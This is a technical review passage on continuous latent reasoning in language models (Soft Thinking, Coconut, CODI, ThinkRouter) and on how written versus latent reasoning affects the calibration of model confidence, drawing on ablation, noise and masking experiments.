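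Over a whole trace, this effect feeds on itself. If the next distribution depends almost entirely on the leading token, the next soft token continues that token's path, and the model comes close to greedy decoding. Wu and colleagues found that the leading tokens of Soft Thinking traces did resemble greedy traces more closely than sampled reasoning did. They also measured average accuracy (%) over eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming:

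| Model | Sampled tokens | Greedy tokens | Soft tokens | Soft tokens with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78.5 | 71.6 | 72.1 | 79.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 82.4 | 82.6 | 80.1 | 83.0 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 83.0 | 76.9 | 79.2 | 83.4 |

Plain soft tokens did worse than sampled tokens on all three models. For the last column, Wu and colleagues added random numbers g[k] to the log-probabilities and made the weight of token k proportional to

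exp((log p[k] + g[k]) / τ)

They drew the numbers from a Gumbel distribution, so token k gets the largest weight with probability exactly p[k]. Since the model follows whichever token has the largest weight, the noise effectively restores random sampling, but leaves some weight on other tokens. The gain over ordinary sampling was about 0.4 to 1 point. Some of that may come from tuning, because Wu and colleagues tried seven values of τ.

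Mixture of Inputs fits the same explanation, since the picked token keeps most of the weight. When Zhuang and colleagues removed that extra weight, leaving a plain mixture, the results were erratic. On Nemotron-Super-49B, the plain mixture raised accuracy on competition mathematics from 54.9% to 60.0% but cut accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, from 39.9% to 16.0%. On Gemma-3-27B, it raised the average over four benchmarks from 40.1% to 41.4%. For QwQ-32B on LiveCodeBench, the plain mixture lowered accuracy by 22.9 points in Zhuang and colleagues' test but by only 4.3 in Wu and colleagues', so the implementation details or the test set evidently matter a lot.

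Rizvi-Martel and colleagues attribute the collapse to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict one next token at a time. They fed equal mixtures of random tokens to Pythia-1B, a model with saved copies from many stages of training. In the fully trained model, entropy dropped steeply in the last layers. When the model had random weights, entropy stayed near its maximum, and across the saved copies it fell gradually as training went on. This makes the architecture an unlikely cause on its own. But an untrained network gives a nearly flat distribution for any input, and training sharpens its predictions after ordinary tokens too, so part of the drop may be unrelated to mixtures. The 60/40 experiment is more specific because it shows which of two continuations the network drops.

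### Coconut solves its puzzle without the latent steps

Unlike Soft Thinking, Coconut trains the model on its continuous inputs. Hao and colleagues designed a logic puzzle, ProsQA, to reward searching over several branches. A question might state that Rex is a dax, every dax is both a wug and a zug, and every wug is a blicket, and then ask whether Rex is a blicket or a gorple.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues used the Coconut method to fine-tune GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. It scored 99.0% on ProsQA, compared with 85.3% for a version that reasoned in words. When they deleted the latent steps and compared the probabilities the model gave to the two possible answers, it still scored 99.0%. Three other small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, lost at most one point.

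In the version that reasons in words, the logit lens showed the correct next link in the chain as most probable at the early steps, and the final answer as most probable only at the end. In the Coconut version, the final answer was most probable from the first latent step, and entropy was close to zero in every layer. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues conclude that the model finds the answer while it reads the question and then copies it from one latent step to the next. The 17 of 500 test questions that the model got right with its latent steps and wrong without them may be exceptions, because the final answer had only about 25% to 35% of the probability on those questions.

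Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, ran a similar ablation with more controls and a second task, GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems in words. Besides Coconut, they tested CODI, a method that trains continuous steps to match the hidden states of a model that reasons in words. Their main control, the pause-token model, went through the same staged training as Coconut, but its latent positions hold fixed vectors that it learned in training, and the program feeds nothing back. They also trained a Coconut model on a disrupted schedule, with material from other stages mixed in 30% of the time. All of these models started from GPT-2:

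| Model | ProsQA (%) | Without latent steps | GSM8K (%) | Without latent steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in words | 79.0 | – | 41.9 | – |
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Pause tokens | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| Coconut, disrupted schedule | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |

Removing Coconut's latent steps barely changed its score on ProsQA but lowered it by 28 points on GSM8K. The pause-token model, which has no feedback, did nearly as well on ProsQA. It also reproduced the pattern that Hao and colleagues had interpreted as a parallel search, in which probability moves towards the right branch and entropy falls as latent steps accumulate. The pattern is therefore poor evidence that continuous feedback performs a search. On GSM8K, where the steps mattered, Aswal and colleagues rarely found two different intermediate results when they read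 out a model's latent steps. Those steps seem to carry out calculations without holding several candidates.

An ablation shows whether a model needs a step, but a step can influence the answer without being needed if the network has another route to that answer. Aswal and colleagues therefore ran each model on one question, copied some of its hidden states into a run on a different question, and measured how much this restored the first question's answer. On ProsQA, copying states from the question restored a great deal, but copying those from the latent positions had no such effect. On GSM8K, the latent positions together restored the most for Coconut and CODI. The ProsQA steps still had some influence, since some of Coconut's answers changed when the researchers greatly amplified the directions to which the answer was most sensitive. They conclude that the influence of latent steps is a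 matter of degree.

### What picking a token repairs

In Hao and colleagues' tests of GPT-2, written reasoning scored higher than Coconut, which uses continuous states, on GSM8K (42.9% against 34.1%) but lower on ProsQA (77.5% against 97.0%). *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Zou, Xiong and Liu, 2026) explains both results by how firmly a model commits at each step. It measures this with the Symbolic Index, I, which is the probability of the most likely token.

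Their account of arithmetic starts from the fact that picking a token removes small errors. Suppose the leading token has a logit of 3 and its nearest rival a logit of 1. Any disturbance that changes the gap by less than 2 leaves the same token in the lead. Under greedy decoding, the next step then receives exactly the embedding it would have received without the disturbance. The size of the gap depends on the index:

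gap ≥ log(I / (1 − I))

This holds because the rival can have a probability of at most 1 − I. An index of 0.99 guarantees a gap of at least 4.6, and an index of 0.6 guarantees only 0.4.

A continuous state goes into the next step with its errors intact. Suppose each step adds random noise with variance σ² to each of d dimensions and multiplies the existing error by L. The expected squared error after M steps is then

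dσ² · (1 − L^(2M)) / (1 − L²)

Zou and colleagues' experiments used six steps. After six steps, the total noise is about 1.3 times that of a single step if L is 0.5, and about 103 times if L is 1.5. Errors compound only when the steps amplify them, and they level off when L is below 1. In a real network, L is an upper limit on the amplification, so the formula describes a worst case.

Zou and colleagues tested this by adding noise to GPT-2's hidden states. The accuracy of written reasoning stayed flat up to a certain noise level, then dropped sharply. Coconut's accuracy declined from the start, faster on GSM8K than on ProsQA.

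The experiment supports the claim that picking a token filters out small errors. The filter is incomplete because the keys and values the model computed from noisy states stay in its cache. If a disturbance is large enough to change the pick, later steps treat the wrong token like any other input. The lack of this filter cannot fully explain Coconut's weak arithmetic. CODI does not pick tokens during its latent steps either, yet it matched written reasoning on GSM8K in Aswal and colleagues' tests, scoring 41.8%.

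Zou and colleagues attribute Coconut's performance on ProsQA to exploration. Its index stayed below 0.6 on this task, which they take as a sign that the model kept several paths open. The ablations contradict this explanation, since the model reaches the same score without the latent steps. Other figures in their comparison suggest that the improvement came from the training schedule. GPT-2 trained to answer ProsQA questions directly scored 76.7%, and Coconut without its staged training scored 76.1%. The staged training thus accounts for the whole improvement, and the pause-token model got most of the same benefit from it. Removing the written steps a few at a time probably teaches the network to solve the puzzle while it reads the question, which would also explain why noise in the latent steps did less damage on ProsQA.

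The measurements of the latent states also conflict. An index below 0.6 implies an entropy of at least 0.67 nats, but Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found entropy close to zero at the latent positions of their fine-tuned GPT-2. The figures may not be comparable, because the two groups trained separate models and Zou and colleagues define the index over "valid tokens". Even if the higher entropy is correct, it does not show that the model is searching when the answer doesn't depend on those states.

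### Where alternatives survive

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues did find superposition in small models that they trained from scratch on a simplified ProsQA with a vocabulary of 40 tokens. The models used i continuous steps to predict the i-th point on the path. In a two-layer model, the latent states gave the most probability to the correct next point but a substantial share to its wrong neighbours. The model scored 94.5% with its latent steps and 13.8% without them. Guessing between two candidates would score about 50%, so removing the steps probably disrupted how the model produces an answer as well as its search. Signs of superposition remained when the researchers first trained a model on written solutions to the same puzzles, so learning to predict tokens doesn't always rule it out.

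Deeper models relied on their latent steps less consistently. Over three training runs, deleting the steps lowered scores by an average of 65 points in two-layer models but only 15 in eight-layer models. Twelve-layer models lost 17 points on average, but with a standard deviation of 27, so their dependence on the steps varied widely between runs. In the deeper models, the final answer also tended to appear early in the readout, as it did in fine-tuned GPT-2. Deeper networks can apparently do more of the search while reading the question, which leaves less for the latent steps to do.

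Width had a clearer effect. Two-layer models with embeddings of up to 128 dimensions gained at most 6.5 points from their latent steps, while a model with 256 dimensions gained 48. The construction by Zhu and colleagues may explain why. It divides each vector into three blocks, each at least as wide as the vocabulary, plus a block for the position in the text. A vocabulary of 40 tokens therefore needs more than 120 dimensions, and QwQ-32B's would need over 450,000. Real networks don't strictly need this many, because they can use directions that are only roughly perpendicular, but a large vocabulary makes it much harder to keep the parts of a mixture distinct.

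Pretrained models might still hold alternatives in a form that the usual readout misses. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) examined Coconut and CODI models on yes-or-no questions that had received both answers across repeated runs. At each latent step, they recorded the probability of the less likely answer, which is 0.5 when the two are evenly split. When they scored the answers in the model's normal answer format, this probability was low from the first step. When they read the latent state through a separate, hand-written prompt, it was considerably higher and fell only at the last step. They infer that the output can settle on one answer while the hidden states still support the other. However, a readout with no information about the answer would also give an even split, so the higher probabilities may partly reflect a weak readout.

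Coconut's loss covers only the remaining text, so it does little to encourage a pretrained model to preserve alternatives. Training on more solutions may not change this. *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes controlled experiments in which neither Coconut nor CODI benefited from additional valid solutions to the same question. Some newer methods instead specify what a continuous step should contain. *MUX* (2026) trains continuous steps towards decodable targets that allow parallel search. *SuperThoughts* (2026) packs two consecutive reasoning tokens from the same path into one vector, which shortens the reasoning but does not combine alternative paths.

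The best evidence that continuous states can keep several alternatives in play comes from small, wide networks trained from scratch on a search they cannot finish while processing the question. In large pretrained models, a soft token's weaker components mostly fade within one pass through the layers. Fine-tuned Coconut has usually settled on its ProsQA answer by the first latent step. In both cases the alternatives disappear even though no token has been picked, so picking tokens cannot be the only cause.

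## Is a model's confidence more accurate when it reasons without words?

Many studies have measured the accuracy of continuous reasoning, but very few have measured the model's confidence. As of December 2026, no published study appears to report calibration error for two matched models, one reasoning in words and the other in continuous states. The existing evidence comes from next-token probabilities recorded during reasoning, entropy before and after training, and agreement among noisy runs.

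There is a theoretical reason to expect a difference. A written trace is one random path among many, and confidence in the leading answer rises on average as the trace grows, even if the reasoning is useless. A deterministic chain of continuous states h₁ to h_M is the only path the model can take for a given question, so

P(a) = P(a | h₁, …, h_M)

When there is only one possible path, this cause of rising confidence disappears. A model split 60/40 between two answers could finish its reasoning still giving the first a probability of 0.6, so a single run would show the split. But the chain would have to keep both answers, and the continuous states of large pretrained models mostly lose the weaker one.

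*How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) compares the variety of solutions that remain possible after latent steps and after written ones. Latent reasoning kept more candidate solutions, though it also pruned some. The extra variety did not necessarily make the right answer more probable. It could still improve calibration if it lowered the model's confidence on questions it gets wrong, but this comparison did not measure that.

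### Confident steps on the way to wrong answers

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *THINKROUTER*, recorded the confidence of two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, in each next token during Soft Thinking. They ran each model three times on GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions) and HumanEval (164 programming problems). They counted a step as low-confidence if the most probable token's probability fell below a threshold, which they varied from 0.1 to 0.95. In most cases, traces that ended in a wrong answer had a smaller share of low-confidence steps than traces that ended in a right one. The difference was clearest at thresholds between 0.4 and 0.9.

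Xu and colleagues' explanation concerns steps where no token is much more likely than the others. Suppose the leading candidates are "then", which continues the current argument, and "alternatively", which abandons it. The average of their embeddings corresponds to neither. Xu and colleagues conjecture that such averages add noise, that the noise accumulates over later steps, and that the model drifts into a poorly supported line of reasoning and becomes confident in it.

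The measurements do not test this sequence of events. Traces that led to right answers had a larger share of uncertain steps, and so more of the mixtures that, according to the conjecture, cause errors. To support the conjecture, researchers would have to show that confidence rises after such mixtures, and that this happens more often in traces that lead to wrong answers. If the network mostly follows the leading token in a mixture, as Wu and colleagues found, there may also be little averaging to cause noise.

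Trace length complicates the result too. Xu and colleagues pooled the steps of all traces, and wrong traces tended to be longer. For example, a right trace with 100 uncertain steps out of 1,000 would have a 10% share of uncertain steps, while a wrong trace with 150 out of 2,000 would have only 7.5%. Soft Thinking's early stop may also contribute. Xu and colleagues set it to end a trace after 256 consecutive low-entropy steps, and it ended 20.4% of Qwen3-8B's traces on GPQA Diamond. If those traces were wrong unusually often, their long confident stretches would produce part of the pattern. The early stop can't explain the pattern for gpt-oss-20b, because none of that model's traces triggered it.

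More seriously, Xu and colleagues did not make the same measurement for written reasoning, so the pattern cannot be attributed to continuous inputs. Other studies of written reasoning are only a rough substitute, because the models, questions and measures all differ. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that the sequence of token confidences separates right traces from wrong ones, mainly near the end. In *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026), token confidence had a weak positive correlation of 0.17 with correctness, the opposite direction from the Soft Thinking result.

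Results for other kinds of continuous reasoning also conflict with the idea that it generally makes models falsely confident. *LaTER* (2026) reports that Qwen3-14B's average entropy tended to rise during a latent phase on competition mathematics. But early latent states often decoded to line breaks or empty strings, and low entropy about a line break has little to do with confidence in an answer. Zou and colleagues likewise treat Coconut's latent reasoning as a state of low certainty. None of these measurements shows the model's confidence in its final answer, which is needed to assess calibration.

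### Sending uncertain steps back to words

Xu and colleagues used their conjecture to design a method, ThinkRouter. When the top token's probability is below a threshold, the program samples one token as in ordinary written reasoning. Otherwise it feeds back a soft token. They compared it with ordinary sampling, Soft Thinking and a control that chose between the two modes at random. The table gives average accuracy (%) on GPQA Diamond and two sets of competition mathematics problems, AIME 2024 and 2025:

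| Model | Sampled tokens | Soft Thinking | Random routing | ThinkRouter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.7 | 47.2 | 47.6 | 56.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.1 | 74.3 | 76.4 | 80.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.9 | 81.0 | 81.7 | 86.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 72.0 | 70.1 | 79.5 | 83.9 |

On the programming tests, the gain over ordinary sampling was only about 1 to 2 points. The large gains in the table are based on few questions. Xu and colleagues used ten questions to choose the threshold for each model and test, which left only 20 in each AIME set. Their GPQA scores for ThinkRouter with Qwen3-8B are also inconsistent. They report 74.8% on the 188 questions left after tuning and 82.1% on all 198, but getting all ten tuning questions right would have raised the score only to 76.1%, so the two scores cannot come from the same runs.

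The gains may come from restoring random sampling rather than from avoiding noisy averages. Soft Thinking without added noise behaves much like greedy decoding. ThinkRouter samples at uncertain steps, where a random choice can change the rest of the trace, and stays close to greedy decoding elsewhere. Random routing, which also restores sampling at about half the steps, produced most of the improvement on gpt-oss-20b. Greedy written reasoning, which uses neither averaging nor sampling, beat Soft Thinking on two of the four models and lost on the other two, so removing the averages does not consistently help by itself.

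Routing also raised the share of low-confidence steps, especially in traces with wrong answers, and moved the confidence curves for right and wrong answers closer together. Xu and colleagues regard this as a benefit because the models no longer became so confident in wrong answers. But it probably makes step confidence less useful to an overseer. Unusually high confidence was a warning sign under Soft Thinking, but right and wrong traces look more alike after routing. The paper's section on "error calibration" doesn't address this, since it counts how many wrong answers ThinkRouter corrected.

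Two other methods use the opposite rule and also report better accuracy. *SwiReasoning* (2025) switches to latent reasoning when entropy rises and returns to words when it falls. CoTS, the method by Yu and colleagues, makes the mixture stronger when the two leading tokens are close. If their probabilities are p₁ and p₂, the share of the mixture in the next input is

α = p₂ / (p₁ + p₂)

With p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0.4, the share is 0.44, and the sampled token supplies the other 0.56. ThinkRouter with a threshold of 0.6 would use the sampled token alone. On Google's Gemma-4-12B, CoTS averaged 86.8% over six benchmarks, compared with 83.0% for SwiReasoning, 81.9% for ordinary sampling and 70.2% for Soft Thinking.

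Although their rules differ, CoTS and ThinkRouter both give a sampled token at least half the weight at uncertain steps, which appears to improve accuracy. When Yu and colleagues let the mixture completely replace the sampled token at steps where the leading tokens were closely matched, average accuracy on Qwen3.5-9B fell from 81.5% to 78.5%. A fixed share equal to the average α gave 79.0%, so adjusting the share to the competition between tokens also helped. But they report no measure of confidence, so these results don't show which rule makes confidence more trustworthy.

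### Training with continuous reasoning, then answering in words

The way a model learns to reason can change its uncertainty even if it later reasons in ordinary tokens. In *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) trained small Llama and Qwen models on mathematics by reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers. One version learned with sampled tokens, a second with soft tokens plus random noise, and a third with "fuzzy" tokens, which are nearly pure single tokens with the same kind of noise.

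Butt and colleagues then tested every version with several ways of reasoning, and written reasoning generally did best, whichever training the model had received. These are their results for Llama 3.2 3B, trained on GSM8K and tested with written reasoning:

| Training | Greedy accuracy (%) | Accuracy of one sampled trace (%) | At least one of 32 samples right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4 | 45.0 | 96.8 |
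| Sampled tokens | 75.9 | 74.3 | 94.1 |
| Fuzzy tokens | 76.7 | 66.4 | 97.4 |
| Soft tokens | 77.2 | 70.6 | 97.9 |

Training with sampled tokens made a single random trace almost as accurate as a greedy one, but lowered the chance that at least one of 32 traces would be right. The entropy measurements fit this result. Before training, the Llama models' entropy rose steeply over a trace when tokens were sampled, but not under greedy decoding. Training with sampled tokens made entropy under sampling much lower, similar to the original pattern under greedy decoding. Soft and fuzzy training left the original entropy patterns roughly unchanged.

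Butt and colleagues suggest that training on sampled tokens makes the model overconfident. The training formulas offer a possible reason. Training on sampled tokens directly increases the log-probability of each token in a successful trace, and repeated rewards can push those probabilities towards 1. With soft tokens, the corresponding log-probability of a step is

−‖h̃ − h‖² / (2σ²) + constant

where h is the mixture that the model computed, h̃ is the same mixture with noise added, and σ is the size of the noise. A reward therefore moves the mixture towards a nearby noisy vector, which need not favor any single token. This would preserve variety for later sampling. Written reasoning can then exploit that variety while using the kind of input the model saw in pretraining, which may be why the combination did so well.

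Tests on unrelated questions give some evidence of overconfidence. After training on GSM8K with sampled tokens, Llama 3B's accuracy on the ARC science questions barely changed, from 72.8% to 73.5%. But the average negative log-probability of each token in the right answer rose from 2.86 to 3.16, so the typical probability of such a token fell by about a quarter. With soft or fuzzy training, the average was 2.89. A model that is right equally often but gives right answers less probability may be too confident when it is wrong. But the result could also reflect a change in preferred wording, and Butt and colleagues do not report calibration error.

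The effect of soft training does not seem to require mixing tokens. Fuzzy training involves almost no mixing but preserved the Llama models' entropy about as well as soft training did. For Qwen 2.5 3B trained on the MATH dataset, the ARC figure was 4.67 before training, 5.62 after training with sampled tokens, 5.49 after soft training and 4.74 after fuzzy training. The noise, or the way the reward acts on it, probably matters more than the mixing.

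### Repeated draws from a deterministic chain

Measuring confidence by how often sampled answers agree requires runs that can differ. When a model reasons in continuous vectors without added noise, its reasoning is the same in every run, and only the written answer can vary. Sampling that answer ten times would estimate the probabilities of the answer tokens after that one chain of reasoning, but it wouldn't show other ways the reasoning could have gone.

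*Parallel Test-Time Scaling for Latent Reasoning Models* (2025) describes two ways to introduce variation artificially between runs. Dropout switches off random parts of the network, and the other method adds Gaussian noise to the latent states. The paper presents dropout as a way to capture epistemic uncertainty and the noise as a way to simulate aleatoric uncertainty. The second label is misleading if aleatoric uncertainty means ambiguity in the question, because the researcher sets the size of the noise. Disagreement among the runs therefore measures sensitivity to a disturbance the researcher chose, whereas sampled written traces vary according to the model's own next-token probabilities.

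Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *GTS*, tested how useful such disturbances are. They ran a GPT-2-based Coconut model 32 times per question with noise and compared each run with a run without noise. For the best of the 32, they measured the change in the log-odds of the right answer's first token, log(p / (1 − p)). With 10% dropout, the average improvement was 1.09, which triples the odds. With 50% dropout, it was −0.87, so even the best run was worse on average than the run without noise. For GPT-2 reasoning in words, ordinary token sampling gave an improvement of 9.94, which can take the right answer from nearly impossible to nearly certain.

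Wang and colleagues tried to improve on fixed noise by training a small module, the Gaussian Thought Sampler, to choose the average direction and the size of the disturbance from the current state. This raised the improvement for Coconut to 1.84. The training reward favors right answers, especially confident ones, so the module can steer the reasoning as well as vary it. Agreement among its runs would therefore reflect both the original model's uncertainty and what the module has learned about finding answers. Wang and colleagues measured whether at least one run was right, not whether agreement predicts accuracy.

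Jerge and Evans (2026), in *NoisyCoconut*, did test that. They took five models that had no training in latent reasoning, fed hidden states back for up to eight steps, and added noise at the first step. Each model produced five answers per question. The table gives accuracy (%) by the number of runs that agreed for two of the models, on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The last row is the calibration error calculated from their counts, with agreement treated as confidence:

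| Runs that agree | Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | gpt-oss-20b, GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | gpt-oss-20b, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 91.2 | 95.1 | 87.3 | 39.1 |
| 4 of 5 | 77.7 | 84.4 | 64.4 | 37.3 |
| 3 of 5 | 62.3 | 71.8 | 51.9 | 36.1 |
| 2 of 5 | 46.1 | 51.4 | 20.3 | 35.9 |
| None | 6.5 | 14.3 | – | 33.3 |
| ECE | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.45 |

Agreement among the five runs is close to a calibrated probability on GSM8K, but on MMLU it is almost useless for gpt-oss-20b, which was right 39% of the time when all five runs agreed and 37% of the time overall. Jerge and Evans fed back the state from this model's first layer because feeding back its final hidden state produced unusable output. The failure may be specific to that setup, but it shows that noisy runs can agree on wrong answers.

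How much of the signal comes from latent reasoning is also unclear. Jerge and Evans' baseline, a single greedy run of Qwen2.5-7B, scored 71.0% on GSM8K. A majority vote over five runs scored 78.2% with latent noise and 76.4% without it. Identical runs could not have improved the score, so something other than the noise must have varied. The variation probably came from the text written after the latent steps, since the example responses contain full written solutions. Most of the improvement may therefore come from ordinary token sampling, and the experiment doesn't show that agreement among latent runs is better calibrated than agreement among written traces.

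### What a matched comparison would require

Welch and colleagues compared several confidence measures in models that interpret images, with and without written reasoning. Answer-token confidence had the lowest calibration error in 13 of 16 settings without reasoning, while sampling agreement had the lowest in 13 of 16 with it. The study is a partial template for comparing written and continuous reasoning, since a comparison that used only one measure could favor either side by accident.

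Such a comparison should start from one base model and give each version the same training questions and amount of training. The versions also have to match in accuracy. If two models are always 90% confident but one is right 80% of the time and the other 70%, their calibration errors are 0.1 and 0.2. CODI on GSM8K is a promising candidate, because in Aswal and colleagues' tests it matched written reasoning and relied on its latent steps. ProsQA would be a poor choice, because Coconut barely depends on its latent steps there. The comparison should also include a pause-token version as a control. If it were as well calibrated as the continuous version, any benefit would come from leaving out the words, not from feeding back vectors.

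GPT-2 is too small for a useful test of stated confidence. Soft Thinking would allow such a test on a large reasoning model, because it changes only the model's input and leaves the weights the same. The written condition should include both greedy and sampled traces, because Butt and colleagues found that entropy can differ greatly between them. The soft-token condition should include runs with and without noise. Otherwise, an apparent effect of continuous reasoning could come from removing randomness.

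Researchers should use the same confidence measures and answer format in every condition, and take the measurements after the reasoning has ended. Agreement between runs is the hardest measure to match. Continuous runs always agree when there is no noise and agree only by chance when there is enough of it, so researchers could get almost any average agreement by adjusting the noise. They should choose the noise level and the sampling temperature by the same rule on separate questions, then keep both fixed for the test. For probe confidence, they should use the same number of labelled answers in each condition. They should also try other probes besides a linear one, because a weak probe could make a continuous model look less informative than it is. In *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (2026), a more elaborate trained reader identified the final answer from a latent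 state in about 74% of cases for both GPT-2 and LLaMA, compared with about 59% for a small neural network.

The tests should cover several subjects and contain enough questions to measure accuracy precisely. When accuracy is near 50%, its standard error is about 1.4 percentage points on the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, but about 9 points on the 30 questions of an AIME set. At least one task should also have answers with known probabilities, such as guessing the color of a ball drawn from an urn with 60 red and 40 blue balls. The correct confidence in "red" is 0.6, so researchers could check directly whether written or continuous reasoning moves the model away from it.

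## Does writing out its reasoning make a model too sure of its answer?

Writing out its reasoning usually makes a model too sure of its answer when confidence is measured by the probability of the answer's tokens. Agreement among sampled answers tends to become better calibrated, while the calibration of stated confidence improves in some experiments and worsens in others. Studies that seem to contradict one another have often measured different kinds of confidence or compared different kinds of written reasoning.

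### Three measures with and without a trace

Welch and colleagues tested four models that answer questions about images: Gemma3-4B, InternVL3-9B, and Qwen3-VL in sizes of 8 and 32 billion parameters. They compared each model's direct answers with those it gave when prompted to think step by step first. The questions came from four datasets. MathVista contains math problems with figures, MMMU-Pro-Vision contains expert-level questions, and OK-VQA contains picture questions that require outside knowledge. The fourth, Oxford-IIIT Pet, in which the model identifies cats and dogs, served as a control because reasoning helps little with it.

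The table averages the published results over the four models. In each cell, the first figure is without written reasoning and the second is with it. "Self-reported" is the probability of "yes" when the model judges its own answer.

| Dataset | Accuracy (%) | ECE, answer-token | ECE, self-reported | ECE, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 58.2 → 63.9 | 0.21 → 0.28 | 0.34 → 0.26 | 0.29 → 0.16 |
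| MMMU-Pro-Vision | 32.2 → 37.9 | 0.42 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.36 | 0.55 → 0.38 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 72.5 → 74.6 | 0.15 → 0.18 | 0.23 → 0.26 | 0.20 → 0.13 |
| OK-VQA | 51.7 → 45.6 | 0.21 → 0.31 | 0.34 → 0.43 | 0.30 → 0.27 |

Answer-token confidence became less well calibrated in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. For InternVL3-9B on MathVista, calibration error rose from 0.047 to 0.200 while accuracy fell from 63.7% to 62.6%, so the model became much more confident without becoming more accurate. Sampling agreement became better calibrated in all 16 combinations, but it had more room to improve because agreement among direct answers was poorly calibrated.

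The calibration of self-reported confidence followed accuracy more closely. It improved on the two datasets where reasoning raised average accuracy by about six points, and worsened on OK-VQA, where accuracy fell by six. This is partly arithmetic, because an overconfident model's calibration error shrinks when more of its answers are right, even if its confidence stays the same.

For this reason, Welch and colleagues relied mainly on the prediction rejection ratio, a measure of discrimination which measures how quickly the error rate falls as the least confident answers are discarded. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0. For Qwen3-VL-8B on MathVista, written reasoning cut the ratio for answer-token confidence from 0.43 to 0.22 and raised the ratio for agreement from 0.35 to 0.68.

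Results for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a version of the same model trained to reason, show why both measures are needed. Its accuracy on MathVista was 80.3%, compared with 63.6% for the ordinary model answering directly. The calibration error of its answer-token confidence was slightly lower, at 0.189 compared with 0.214, but its rejection ratio was only 0.011. These figures are consistent with about 99% confidence in nearly every answer. Calibration error fell because more answers were right, even though the model's confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

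Agreement had a weakness too. On Oxford-IIIT Pet, reasoning improved its calibration but worsened its ranking of answers. Its rejection ratio fell for all four models, from 0.53 to 0.26 for Qwen3-VL-8B.

### How a trace makes its own answer predictable

Welch and colleagues call their explanation implicit answer conditioning. By the time a model gives its answer, the trace has usually reached a conclusion, so the answer tokens are easy to predict from the text before them. The probability of those tokens then measures how well the answer fits the trace. In one example, a model gave a length as 3 inches instead of 2. The probability of "3" rose sharply as the trace converged on it, and ended higher than without reasoning.

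The convexity argument already implies that confidence in the leading answer rises on average as a trace grows. Implicit answer conditioning adds that the rise is about the same for right and wrong answers. Let s(a | x) be the confidence in answer a to question x without a trace, and s(a | x, r) the confidence after trace r. The claim is that

average of s(a | x, r) − s(a | x) over right answers ≈ the same average over wrong answers

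For Qwen3-VL-8B on MathVista, the two averages stayed close throughout the trace. An equal average rise would not damage the ranking by itself, since adding the same amount to every confidence preserves their order. The ranking gets worse if the size of the rise varies between questions for reasons unrelated to correctness. One such reason may be how often the answer appears in the trace. On all four datasets, answers that appeared more often had higher answer-token confidence, even among wrong answers. Longer traces had lower confidence, so length does not explain this pattern. Agreement and self-reported confidence hardly varied with the number of mentions.

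To test the explanation directly, Welch and colleagues replaced every mention of the predicted answer in a trace with a mask and recalculated the probability of that same answer. As a control, they masked an equal number of randomly chosen tokens. They used only traces that contained the answer, which left 3,900 questions from OK-VQA. The table gives the rejection ratio of answer-token confidence for Qwen3-VL-8B:

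| Text before the answer | OK-VQA | MathVista |
|---|---|---|
| No trace | 0.498 | 0.522 |
| Original trace | 0.141 | 0.115 |
| Trace with the answer masked | 0.475 | 0.200 |
| Trace with random tokens masked | 0.210 | −0.032 |

Hiding the answer recovered 94% of the lost ranking quality on OK-VQA, far more than random masking did, but only 21% on MathVista. A mathematics trace can determine its result without stating it. If the trace contains "340 + 68", for example, the answer is still easy to work out when "408" is masked. Masking may also damage the calculation, as the control suggests. The published comparison covers only ranking, so it does not show how much masking lowered the confidence itself.

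In a more extreme test, the researchers asked Qwen3-VL-8B to reason and answer repeatedly within one conversation, with all its earlier reasoning and answers still in context. They used 200 questions from MathVista. The log-probability of the answer was clearly below zero in the first round but close to zero, a probability near 1, after just one more. The model only had to copy an answer already in the conversation, so the high probability isn't evidence that the answer is right.

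### Updates that follow the starting belief

A trace can also mislead if it mostly collects support for the model's first opinion. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) devised a test for this that doesn't require the right answers. It relies on the Bayesian rule that the average of a reasoner's possible future beliefs must equal its present belief. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance but knows that another hour of thought usually takes such forecasts to 80%. The forecaster already has a reason to say 80%. Further thought can move the forecast up or down, but nobody should be able to predict the direction from the starting figure.

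The rule permits confidence in the leading answer to rise, as it does when half of the traces take a belief in A from 0.6 to 0.9 and the other half take it to 0.3. The rule forbids a systematic drift towards A among cases that started out favouring A. He and colleagues measure such drift with a regression:

change in belief = M · starting belief + constant + error

The slope M, called the Martingale Score, is zero for a rational reasoner. If M is 0.1, a belief that starts at 0.9 rises by 0.04 more per step than one that starts at 0.5.

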